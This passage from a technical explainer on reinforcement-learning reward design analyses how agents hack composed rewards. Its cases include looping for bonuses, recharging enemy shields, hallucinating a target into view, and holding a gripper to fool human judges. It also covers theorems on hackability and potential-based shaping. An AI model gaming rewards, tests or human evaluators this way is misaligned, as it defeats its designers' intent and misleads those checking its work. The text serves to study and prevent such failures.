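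The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players. According to OpenAI, it also scored more than is possible by completing the course normally. If so, the agent was hacking its reward and was not in a learning trap.

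The time the targets take to reappear sets a lower limit on L in the formula. If they took ten times as long, the boat would still hit three targets per lap, but the loop would be worth only about a tenth as much. The scoring rule shows none of this. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a designer has to examine the whole environment along with the reward, and they doubt that the boat would have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon.

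OpenAI did not report fixing the score. Its post suggests instead that an agent could imitate human players, who nearly all try to finish. It also suggests having people judge some of the agent's episodes, or inferring from many other racing games that finishing is what matters. For this one loop, counting each target once per race would have been a simpler change.

Agents playing NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, exploited another ready-made score. To win, a player must bring an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon back to the surface. Agents almost never do this, so researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which goes up when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. Dharna and colleagues recount that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels to kill monsters and didn't try to go deeper.

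This loop is looser than the boat's, since each monster is new and the agent never returns to exactly the same state. But any monster will do for earning the reward, so the agent can keep collecting it as long as new monsters appear. A perfect player might well have scored more by winning the game. For agents with almost no chance of winning, that reward was too unlikely to outweigh the steady reward from weak monsters.

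Game designers write these scores for people, who know that the point is to win the race or escape the dungeon. A researcher who reuses such a score for training inherits subtask rewards that nobody checked for that purpose. But writing a reward specifically for training doesn't prevent reward hacking either, as a StarCraft II benchmark shows.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in program controls the other side. Success is the proportion of battles won, and a battle that reaches the time limit counts as a defeat. Enemy units of the Protoss race have shields that an attacker must wear down before it can damage their health. The shields recharge when nobody has attacked the unit for a while.

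*SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), which introduces a lighter copy of the benchmark, describes the reward. At each step, all agents receive 1 for each health or shield point the enemy has just lost, plus 10 for each enemy unit killed and 200 for winning. The benchmark then scales the total so that a complete victory should earn 20.

In a battle against five Zealots, a common Protoss unit with 100 health points and 50 shield points, the possible total is 5 × 150 + 5 × 10 + 200 = 1,000 points. Scaling makes each point worth 0.02, so winning earns a bonus of 4 and stripping one Zealot's shield earns 1. Stripping the same shield four times therefore earns as much as the bonus for winning.

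Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents repeatedly passed up chances to kill Protoss units, let the shields recharge and then attacked again. Like the parcel robot under a time limit, agents could in principle do this for most of a battle and still win just before the end, so the win rate alone might not reveal it.

The researchers later patched the exploit, but Michalski and colleagues warn that the total reward can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. As described, the rule can therefore still reward the agent twice for the same health or shield points, although that doesn't mean later agents let shields recharge on purpose. Subtracting every point the enemy regains would eliminate the double reward.

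Another common repair is to reward each event only once, but this depends on recognising repeats. Peter Whidden built an agent that learned to play Pokémon Red and, to encourage exploration, rewarded it for each new screen. The program stored earlier screens and gave the reward only if the current one differed enough from all of them. Outdoors, the agent stopped in an area with moving water, flowers and passers-by, where small changes in the picture kept counting as new screens. Dharna and colleagues report that the repair was to require a larger difference. The agent then explored the rest of the map.

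### Searching a reward for loops

A designer can look for these loops before training begins by listing every event that earns a reward. For a composed reward, the list comes from the written formula. For a ready-made score, someone has to reconstruct it from the game's rules or code. The parcel example has three entries, one for each bonus. A reward for gradual change needs two entries, one for each direction. For the bicycle, the list would have shown a reward for getting closer and nothing for getting further away.

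For each event, the designer should next ask what would have to happen before it could be rewarded again. The agent might reverse the event, as when the robot drops the parcel. The environment might restore what the event used up, as with the targets and the shields, or supply a new instance, as with the monsters. If the program rewards an event only once, the designer should check what it counts as the same event. In the parcel example, only the pick-up can be rewarded more than once.

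The last step is to compute what the cycle is worth. Many cycles contain several rewards and costs, so the formula needs a small extension. Let C be the sum of everything the agent earns and loses in one pass, discounted to the start of the pass. Then

V = C/(1 − γᴸ)

and the loop is a danger wherever V exceeds the value of finishing from the same state. If the episode has a time limit, the designer should also count how many passes fit before the agent has to start finishing.

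L should be the length of the shortest pass that a well-trained agent could manage, which may be much shorter than the designer's first guess. If the parcel robot learns to drop the parcel and grab it again within 3 steps, the loop is worth 32.7 instead of 9.46, and the final reward has to exceed 47.6 instead of 12.9. A designer who had set the final reward to 20, to leave a margin above 12.9, would still get a robot that never delivers.

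Comparing the two values from several states also helps. With the original rewards and a 10-step loop, a robot that has passed the door and is within five steps of the shelf does better by delivering the parcel. From six steps away, it does better by repeatedly dropping it, so a test that always started beside the shelf would miss the problem.

When looping is worth more than delivering, the same numbers can be used to check how robust a fix would be. A penalty of 0.03 per step is enough to make the parcel robot deliver if the loop takes 10 steps, because a robot that loops forever keeps incurring it. If the loop takes 3 steps, the penalty has to be 0.38. Giving the pick-up bonus only once works for any loop length and any discount factor. The robot then gains nothing by dropping the parcel, and delivering it is still worth 7.51 from the moment of pick-up.

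## Finding subtasks that can be completed without advancing the task

Even if the parcel robot can earn its pick-up bonus only once per episode, it can still earn subtask rewards in ways that don't help deliver the parcel, or that even make delivery harder.

### Doing one subtask in a way that spoils the next

Say the robot can grip the parcel in two ways. A quick grip takes 10 steps, as before, but the parcel sits so badly in the gripper that half the attempts to shelve it fail. A careful grip takes 15 steps, but shelving then always works. With γ = 0.99, the pick-up bonus is worth 0.90 with the quick grip and 0.86 with the careful one. Over the whole task, the quick grip earns 4.67 on average and the careful grip 7.32. A policy trained only to pick up parcels will therefore learn the worse grip.

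Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, distinguishes two kinds of optimal policy for a task that a programmer has divided into subtasks. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask, given the policies for any smaller subtasks inside it. It is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all the policies that the division permits. The quick grip is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

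In Dietterich's example, a robot must leave one room and reach a goal in the next, with a penalty of 1 per move. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. If the subtask of leaving the room gives the same reward for either door, the robot takes the nearer one. A robot that starts one move from the lower door and three from the upper one therefore takes 7 moves to reach the goal instead of 5.

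The designer can fix this by giving each way of finishing a subtask the value of what can follow it, here −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower. For the parcel robot, the designer would add 4.16 to the pick-up bonus after a quick grip and 7.51 after a careful one. These values depend on how well the robot performs the later subtasks, which it may not have learned yet. Dietterich describes an earlier algorithm by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses at the values and keeps correcting them. It reaches a hierarchically optimal policy, but it has to solve the subtasks repeatedly, which isn't always faster than learning the undivided task. Dietterich settled for recursive optimality because a policy that doesn't depend on its context is easier to reuse.

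Training a single policy on the whole composed reward avoids the problem only if later rewards are weighted heavily enough. At γ = 0.90, the discounted return for the whole task is 0.42 with the quick grip and 0.26 with the careful grip, so the quick grip is still the better choice. A robot that has never shelved a parcel also can't tell which grip is better for shelving, like the arm with the unusable grip in the brick-stacking study.

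The same difficulty arose on a larger scale when OpenAI trained an agent to make a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) rewarded the agent for 15 kinds of item that a player collects on the way. Most items earned reward only up to a fixed quantity. For example, each of the first 11 blocks of cobblestone earned 1/11, and the first stone pickaxe earned 1. The agent needs cobblestone and a crafting table to make the stone pickaxe, but the fastest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down as soon as the wooden pickaxe is ready, which leaves the table behind.

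Picking up the table takes a few seconds. At the study's discount factor of 0.999, even a delay of 100 steps would reduce the cobblestone reward by only a tenth, so the composed reward presumably favours taking the table. An agent that leaves it behind is in a learning trap. Dharna and colleagues say that pretraining on videos of human players often helped because people rarely abandon tools they will need later.

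To test for this failure, a designer can sort episodes by how the robot finished one subtask and compare how often it succeeded at the next. Twenty attempts with each grip would usually reveal a difference as large as the one in the parcel example. The designer has to include ways of finishing that the trained robot no longer uses, for instance by having a person demonstrate them. If the robot always uses the quick grip, its records show that shelving is hard, but not whether the grip is the cause.

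### Meeting a condition for the wrong reason

Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the agent may still earn it without advancing the task. Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, trained a simulated arm to stack three cubes. The reward included a one-time bonus of 150 for each subgoal and another 150 for the complete stack. In one experiment, the arm used a single cube to collect all three one-time bonuses and never placed the other two cubes. At 150 each, those bonuses make up 450 of the 600 bonus points available.

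The check evidently didn't require a different cube for each bonus, though the published description doesn't give the details of the fault. One fix would be to count the cubes that are in place at the same time, and to give a bonus only when that count exceeds its previous maximum for the episode. A single cube could then earn only one bonus, however often the arm moved it.

Dharna and colleagues report that the Minecraft agent collected rewards for items it hadn't made. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, a useless phantom copy appears in the inventory, and the reward function counted these copies. The researchers thought this was the main reason one version of the agent never learned even the steps leading to its first pickaxe. A version with extra pretraining on the opening minutes of the game did not get stuck, because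 it could make real tools and use them to earn rewards that can't be reached with phantom ones.

The check for final success can have the same weakness as the subtask conditions in both cases above. *Motif* (2023) describes NetHack agents whose task was to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Their reward combined a reward for finding the Oracle with one learned from a language model's judgements of game events. The best agent almost never left the first level. It waited for a monster called a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that change how other monsters look. The agent then stayed near another monster without attacking until it looked like the Oracle. The program checked only for the Oracle's appearance, so it recorded a success. Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40%.

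An agent trained on the task reward alone did not find this exploit. Training on the learned reward as well apparently led the agent to survive for the thousands of steps that the exploit requires, and the faulty check then rewarded the exploit. The researchers call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward on its own led to acceptable behaviour. Slightly rewording the language model's instructions produced an agent that went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. When the researchers stopped counting successes during hallucination, *Motif* still performed well, though with a lower success rate.

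Training an agent on each reward term separately takes little compute and is worth doing, but it can miss an exploit that requires skills learned from one term and a fault in another. A more direct test is to check whether the agent can use what it has supposedly achieved. For example, it should be able to use a crafting table to make a pickaxe, and a brick it has grasped should stay in its hand when the arm moves. The designer can also try to satisfy each check without doing the subtask, by placing objects in wrong arrangements in a simulator and seeing which arrangements earn reward.

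The problem remains when a person does the judging. Dharna and colleagues describe a case where people watched a simulated robot through one camera and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

### Ending the episode early or late

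An agent's actions often decide when an episode ends, so the agent can exploit the episode's length. The arm in the cube-stacking study learned to delay the end. At one stage of training, it had to place two cubes, and the episode ended when both were in position. The arm placed the first cube correctly, then used the second to push the first aside.

Anca and colleagues attribute this to how they collected experience. Training used windows with a fixed number of steps, and one window could span several episodes. Every new episode started with the cubes far from their targets, where the distance terms made the reward strongly negative. The arm avoided those negative rewards by not finishing the current episode. This explanation assumes that losses in the next episode counted against finishing the current one. The return is usually defined to stop at the end of an episode, so the training set-up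 may have contributed to the problem as much as the reward did.

The researchers raised the bonuses to make finishing more attractive, but very large bonuses led the arm to throw cubes towards their targets without building a tower. With smaller bonuses of 15 points instead of 150, the arm learned to place the first cube but got no further.

An agent can also gain by delaying when it is rewarded for each step it spends in some condition, as with the lifting term in *FOCUS*. If the parcel robot received 0.15 for every step it spent beside the shelf, waiting there forever would give a discounted return of 0.15/(1 − 0.99) = 15, while shelving the parcel immediately would give 10 and end the episode.

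Step penalties have the opposite effect. Suppose the parcel robot loses c at every step, and can end the episode at step 5 by falling over. After discounting, the penalties for 50 steps add up to 39.5c and those for 5 steps to 4.9c. Delivering the parcel then has a return of 7.69 − 39.5c, and falling over has a return of −4.9c. Falling over is the better choice if

7.69 − 39.5c < −4.9c, or c > 0.22

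With a penalty of 0.25, delivering earns −2.18 and falling over earns −1.23. This limits the use of step penalties against loops. Stopping the robot from repeating a 3-step loop would take a penalty of 0.38, which is well above 0.22, so the robot would deliberately fall over instead of looping.

A smaller penalty can have the same effect on a robot that is still learning. For example, a robot might always get through the door but shelve the parcel in only 20% of its attempts, with the episode ending at step 50 either way. Its bonuses are worth 2.85 on average, which lowers the threshold to 0.08. At a penalty of 0.1, this robot earns −1.10 by trying to deliver and −0.49 by falling over, so it is likely to learn to fall, and it then gets no more practice at shelving. This is a learning trap because a skilled robot would earn 3.74 by delivering at the same penalty, whereas falling over at a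 penalty of 0.25 is reward hacking.

Penalizing failure helps if the penalty is large enough. *π∗0.6* subtracts 1 from the reward for each step and C for a failed episode. If failing early saves n steps and an honest attempt succeeds with probability q, the honest attempt has the higher expected reward only if C > n/q. For example, if failing early saves 45 steps and the success rate is 20%, C must exceed 225. For a fully trained robot that nearly always succeeds, C only has to exceed about 45, so a value chosen for that robot would be much too low at the start of training.

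A designer can list every way an episode can end and compute the return from ending it that way as soon as possible. The designer can then compare each result with the average return from attempting the task at the agent's current success rate, which is usually much lower than the return from a perfect run. During training, episodes that get shorter while the success rate stays flat suggest that the agent is failing on purpose. Episodes that get longer after the agent has learned most of the subtasks suggest that it is stalling.

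### Leaving something out of the reward

The parcel robot's reward has no term for the condition of the parcel. If rough handling saves one step, it raises the return by about 1%. The best policy under this reward will therefore handle the parcel roughly whenever that gets it to the shelf even slightly faster, no matter how much it damages the contents.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when such an omission must end badly. They describe the world by a list of attributes that the designer cares about, and give the robot a reward that depends on only some of them. Their result needs these assumptions:

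- The designer's utility rises with every attribute, and the written reward rises with every attribute it includes.
- All attributes draw on a shared limited resource, so that beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The robot keeps improving the written reward until it approaches the highest value attainable.
- For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach it form a closed and bounded set, so that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
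- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

Under the first three assumptions, if the robot settles in a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute further and spend the freed resource on one that increases the reward. If the other two assumptions also hold, utility eventually falls below any given level, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough for that level. If the fourth assumption fails, there is some incomplete reward for which utility does not fall this way. The fourth assumption holds, for example, when each attribute has diminishing returns, adding less and less utility for the resource it uses.

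Their worked example is a system that recommends content. Its utility is the sum of four attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community), and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best balance is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Maximising only revenue and engagement raises those two to 7.07 each and leaves the others at 0, for a utility of 14.1. The loss is modest because the omitted attributes can't fall below zero. The parcel robot's loss is similarly limited, because there is a limit to how much damage it can do to one parcel.

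The assumption about a shared resource matters most in practice. In the cleaning robot example, cleaning one room does not prevent the robot from cleaning another. Skalse and colleagues show that if all three rooms are equally important and the written reward leaves out only the kitchen, no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the written reward but lower on the true reward. The robot gains nothing by cleaning the kitchen or by neglecting it. Speed and careful handling, however, do compete, because handling things carefully takes time.

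Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The robot can hold every attribute the reward omits at its present level, which is difficult if nobody has listed those attributes. Or the designer can revise the reward as training changes the situation, always including the attributes that currently matter most. In their model, the second remedy works only if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to react.

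The designer of a composed reward can ask what would bother a person watching a successful episode, and record those quantities without including them in the reward. For the parcel robot, these might be dents, gripper force and collisions with furniture. A quantity that gets steadily worse as the reward rises probably needs its own term. Anca and colleagues penalised their arm for touching the table because contact would cause trouble on a real robot. But adding a term for everything can also cause problems. Freitag and colleagues found that agents collected reward from the side terms and never learned the task.

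### Why almost every composed reward is hackable

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues mentioned earlier sets a general limit on repairs of this kind. It applies when the agent may use any stochastic policy, meaning one that can choose its actions at random. A written reward and a true reward are then unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or if one of them gives every policy the same return, as a constant reward does. In every other case, some change of policy raises the written return and lowers the true one.

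The proof rests on visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the number of times it is expected to take action a in state s, with later visits discounted. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

The return is therefore linear in the visit counts, whatever the reward function. If we treat the counts as coordinates, each policy is a point, and all the points that tie with it under one reward lie on a flat surface. The written reward and the true reward each have such a surface through the same point. If the surfaces differ, they cross, and the points in one wedge between them have a higher written return and a lower true return than the original policy. Small changes in a stochastic policy's action probabilities can move its point in every direction the environment permits, so some policy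 lies in that wedge. The wedge is absent only if the surfaces coincide, in which case the two rewards rank the policies either in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, and opposite orders are plainly hackable.

A simplified parcel task shows the effect of random choice. The subtask rewards are 1 for picking up the parcel and 10 for shelving it, and the true reward is 1 for a delivery. There is no door bonus and no discounting.

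| Behaviour | Written return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Picks up the parcel and stops | 1 | 0 |
| Delivers the parcel | 11 | 1 |
| Always picks up the parcel, delivers it half the time | 6 | 0.50 |
| Delivers the parcel 52% of the time, otherwise does nothing | 5.72 | 0.52 |

Among the first three behaviours, none has both a higher written return and a lower true return than another. The last two behaviours are random mixtures of the first three, and the written and true rewards rank these two mixtures in opposite orders.

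Restricting the set of policies can therefore remove the problem. Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has at least one unhackable partner that is neither equivalent to it nor trivial, unless all the policies have the same visit counts. The deterministic policies of a finite environment form a finite set. But the theorem only guarantees that some partner exists, and the designer's composed reward may not be one. Restricting the agent to policies close to the best one, or to nearly deterministic policies, doesn't help. The original result still holds because small changes in every direction remain possible within those sets.

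A composed reward can be hackable under this definition and still work in practice. In the table, delivering the parcel is the best behaviour under both rewards, so an agent that fully maximises the written reward does what the designer wants. The reversal loses only 0.02 deliveries per episode, but it makes the reward hackable just as a disastrous reversal would. The definition also counts pairs in which training would never find the better behaviour. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They stress that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. The theorem does rule out a proof of safety that ignores which policies training is likely to reach.

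More capable training finds more subtasks that can be completed without advancing the task. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) accept that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch a failure once they identify it. But they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They prove that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent pursuing a fixed reward for outcomes will do catastrophic harm unless the reward contains a prohibitive amount of information about what the designer wants. Under the same conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capability by the right amount gives valuable results.

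## Paying for progress so that loops earn nothing

Potential-based shaping makes the parcel robot pay back its pick-up bonus whenever it drops the parcel. The designer gives every state a number Φ, the potential, which expresses how far the task has progressed, and adds only the discounted change in that number to the task's own reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the state before the action and s′ is the state after it. The repairs to the bicycle and image-navigation rewards used the same idea without γ.

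### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to a task's reward R never changes which policies are optimal, whatever values the designer chooses for Φ. According to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025), Porteus had published a similar result in 1975.

The proof, which Klassen sets out in steps, uses Q-values. Q\*(s, a) is the average return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, so the best action in a state is the one with the highest Q-value. An action is worth the reward it brings plus the discounted value of the best action available next. This relation is called the Bellman equation:

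Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q\*(s′, a′)]

E averages over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the next action a′. The proof rearranges this equation.

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. The left side becomes Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s).
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) inside the average and subtract it again. Φ(s′) is the same whichever action comes next, so the subtracted copy can move inside the maximum:

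   Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

3. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s), and F for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s):

   Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

The last line is the Bellman equation for the task with reward R + F. When γ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so Q̂ gives the Q-values of the shaped task. They differ from the original Q-values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. The same relation holds for any fixed policy, so shaping does not change how far a policy falls short of the best one.

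A shorter argument, in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), adds up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps. Each state along the way contributes its potential when the agent arrives and loses it again when the agent leaves, and after discounting the two amounts cancel. Only the two ends remain:

shaped return = original return + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot affect the starting state s₀. In an endless episode, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero if Φ is bounded. In an episode that ends, the designer has to handle it separately.

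### The parcel example with a potential

Let Φ be 0 while the robot isn't holding the parcel, 1 while it holds the parcel before the door, and 2 while it holds the parcel beyond the door. The task's own reward is the 10 for shelving, and Φ is 0 once the episode has ended. With γ = 0.99, the shaping rewards are:

| Event | Calculation | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|
| A step without the parcel | 0.99 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
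| Picking up the parcel before the door | 0.99 × 1 − 0 | 0.99 |
| Holding it for a step before the door | 0.99 × 1 − 1 | −0.01 |
| Dropping it before the door | 0.99 × 0 − 1 | −1 |
| Carrying it through the door | 0.99 × 2 − 1 | 0.98 |
| Holding it for a step beyond the door | 0.99 × 2 − 2 | −0.02 |
| Dropping it beyond the door | 0.99 × 0 − 2 | −2 |
| Shelving it, which also earns the 10 | 0 − 2 | −2 |

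Suppose the robot picks up the parcel, holds it for three steps and drops it. Discounted to the start, this loop earns

0.99 − 0.01 × (0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³) − 0.99⁴ × 1 = 0.9900 − 0.0294 − 0.9606 = 0

The small charges for holding the parcel are needed to make this come out exactly. The robot repays its bonus later than it received it, and discounting makes a late repayment cheaper, so the charges make up the difference. In general, a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s earns

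γᴸΦ(s) − Φ(s) = −(1 − γᴸ)Φ(s)

This is zero for a loop of any length that starts from a state with Φ = 0, whatever the robot does along the way. If the loop starts from a state with Φ = 1 and takes 10 steps, the robot loses 0.096, exactly what it would lose by standing still with the parcel for 10 steps. The robot therefore gains nothing by going round a loop instead of waiting.

The totals for three behaviours, each from the start of the episode, show the effect:

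| Behaviour | Return with the original bonuses | Return with potential-based shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers the parcel at step 50 | 7.69 | 6.05 |
| Picks up the parcel and stands still for ever | 0.90 | 0 |
| Drops the parcel and picks it up again every 10 steps | 9.46 | 0 |

All three returns in the last column equal what the robot would get from the final reward alone. For the delivery, the discounted shaping rewards add up to zero (0.90 − 0.16 + 0.72 − 0.25 − 1.21 = 0).

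Shaping also removes the incentive to use the quick grip, which spoils half the robot's attempts to shelve the parcel. With shaping, only the final reward counts, so the careful grip is better than the quick one even at γ = 0.90 (0.030 against 0.026).

Shaping changes the timing of the reward. The robot receives 0.99 as soon as it picks up the parcel, and a learning algorithm that updates its estimates after each step can use that immediately. An algorithm that compares only the total returns of whole episodes gets no help. As *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out, if the potential is zero at the end, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return, as they do under a sparse reward.

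### Counting subgoals

Ng, Harada and Russell tested a potential of this kind on a grid where the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The state recorded which flags the agent already had. Klassen gives the potential as

Φ(s) = −t × (5 − n − 0.5)/5

where n is the number of subgoals completed and t is a rough estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. The formula treats the four flags and the goal as five equal stretches of work, and assumes that the agent is halfway through the current one. If t were 40, the potential would start at −36 and rise by 8 with each flag, reaching −4 after the fourth.

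The potential is negative because it estimates the return still to come, and every step on the basic version of this grid gave a reward of −1. Ng, Harada and Russell recommend such estimates because the ideal potential is the best achievable return from each state. With that potential, the best action in every state has a shaped value of zero and all other actions have negative values, so the agent can find the best action by looking one step ahead. They also tried a more finely tuned estimate on the flag grid.

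### In what sense the condition is necessary

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal, unless the designer knows something more about the task. This means that no other form is safe in all environments, though a particular bonus can still be safe in a particular environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the result as a claim that every useful shaping reward must come from a potential.

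*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that one-time bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which course of action the agent prefers. Suppose the parcel robot has a second route that avoids the door and reaches the shelf at step 40 instead of step 50. The final reward is worth 6.69 on this route and 6.05 on the route through the door. A one-time bonus of 1 for passing the door at step 30 raises the value of the longer route to 6.79, so the robot takes it. In a building without a second route, the same bonus does no harm. With the potential instead of the bonus, the robot takes the shorter route wherever there is one.

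### Conditions that are easily broken

The guarantee depends on details of the implementation, and a program that gets them wrong will usually run without any error.

The potential at the end of an episode is the detail most likely to cause trouble. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first earns a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, entering the first state earns 100 + 10γ and entering the second earns 1,000γ, minus the current state's potential in both cases. The agent therefore prefers the second state whenever γ is above about 0.1.

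The remedy is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode ends, which is why the robot loses 2 when it shelves the parcel. If final states kept their potentials, a robot that fell over just beyond the door would keep its shaping reward too. The penalty is therefore needed, even though it comes at the moment of success and a designer may be tempted to delete it as a mistake.

Time limits raise the same problem, because an episode that stops after a fixed number of steps also has a last state. If the parcel robot's episodes stopped after 50 steps and the last state kept its potential, the robot would earn 0.99⁵⁰ × 2 = 1.21 for holding the parcel beyond the door at step 50 without delivering it. Grześ therefore requires the last state to have a potential of zero here too.

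Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, kept the potential at the time limit, reasoning that the task has not really ended. With episodes of up to 324 steps and γ = 0.99, the leftover term was at most 4% of the largest potential. The potential should stay if the learning algorithm adds its own estimate of future rewards when time runs out, but it should be zero if the algorithm treats the time limit as the end of the task.

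The discount factor in the shaping term has to match the learner's. Designers often leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which differs from the correct term as follows:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The extra part gives the agent a small reward for every step it spends in a state with a high potential. For example, suppose the parcel robot is standing in front of the shelf, where Φ = 2. Under the correct rule, waiting forever brings a penalty of 0.02 per step, for a discounted total of 2, and shelving the parcel also brings a penalty of 2. Any positive final reward therefore makes shelving better than waiting. Without the γ, waiting brings no penalty and shelving still brings a penalty of 2, so the robot shelves the parcel only if the final reward exceeds 2. The reward of 10 is large enough, but the guarantee no longer holds for every positive reward.

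Leaving out γ is consistent when the return is also undiscounted, as in *IG-RFT*. The subtask potential in *IG-RFT* depends only on how much of the episode has passed, and rises around the times when the subtasks ended. The subtask rewards add up to the same total in every episode, so the robot can't increase that total by repeating a subtask.

Some designers reward increases in the potential but ignore decreases, to avoid discouraging the agent. This does much more damage. For the parcel robot, it removes the penalty for dropping the parcel and brings back the original loop, now worth 9.36.

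Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested such a one-sided reward on agents that had to cross a small grid. The potential was minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start. Stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0, while reaching the goal earns less than 1. None of the 20 agents learned the task, and they looped in almost every test episode. Agents that received the full difference in potential learned the task in most runs. Clipping large rewards to a fixed range can have a similar effect to the one-sided reward if it reduces losses more than gains.

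The potential may also change during training, for example when a program keeps improving its estimate of progress. The guarantee still holds if the shaping reward uses the potential of one state at the time the agent left it and the potential of the next state at the time the agent arrived. Bahrpeyma points out that when an algorithm stores and reuses old experience, the two terms no longer cancel if the program updates only the arrival term of a stored step. Updating both terms with the current potential avoids this, but the reward then changes slightly with each update.

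### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy for the task's own reward, even if that reward is flawed. If the parcel robot's reward ignores damage to the contents, rough handling remains the best policy after shaping. If the success check mistakes a flipped brick for a stacked one, shaping preserves that error. Mistakes in Φ are less serious because they don't change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on this, because its potential comes from a model whose judgements of progress may be wrong.

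Shaping may not speed up learning either. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount, for instance by steering the agent away from the states it needs to explore. Training may then never find the best policy, even though shaping leaves that policy unchanged.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, explains how the potential affects learning. The result concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects one entry after each step. The size of the correction is proportional to an error:

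error = r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Given the same experience, a learner that receives shaping rewards and starts with every estimate at zero makes the same corrections as one that receives no shaping rewards but starts with every estimate in state s at Φ(s). On the first step, both have an error of r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because the potentials come from the shaping reward for the first learner and from the starting estimates for the second. If their corrections have been equal so far, the same calculation shows that the next ones will be equal too.

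After the same experience, the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s) in each state. Because that difference is the same for every action in a state, both learners behave identically under any rule that depends only on how much better one action looks than another, as nearly all common rules do. Shaping is thus equivalent to giving the agent an initial estimate of each state's value, which experience then corrects.

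The equivalence also shows why shaping can backfire. Wiewiora notes that an agent may need time exponential in the size of the problem to find the goal even once if its value estimates start too low, but needs only polynomial time if they start too high and actions have predictable results. The equivalence is exact for tables of values, but Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming it holds for neural networks.

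Even the ideal potential can fail if it doesn't suit the agent's starting value estimates. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Q-learning agents on a 25-by-25 grid with the best achievable return as the potential. When all estimates started at 1 or at −1, the agents had not learned the task after 100,000 steps. When they started at 0, the agents learned quickly but took much longer to become reliable, and starting at 0.01 removed that delay. An agent that starts at 1 has to try every action in every state before it finds the best one, while an agent that starts at −1 keeps repeating the first action it tries, because even a poor action tends to look good by comparison.

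Starting estimates are hard to control in a neural network, so Müller and Kudenko instead add a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones. This has the same effect on ordinary steps as changing the starting estimates. But the step that ends an episode then carries a large reward or penalty, which can lead the agent to end episodes early or avoid ending them.

They also describe a problem with potentials that rise gradually. When Φ is positive, a step forward earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential by more than

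Φ(s) × (1 − γ)/γ

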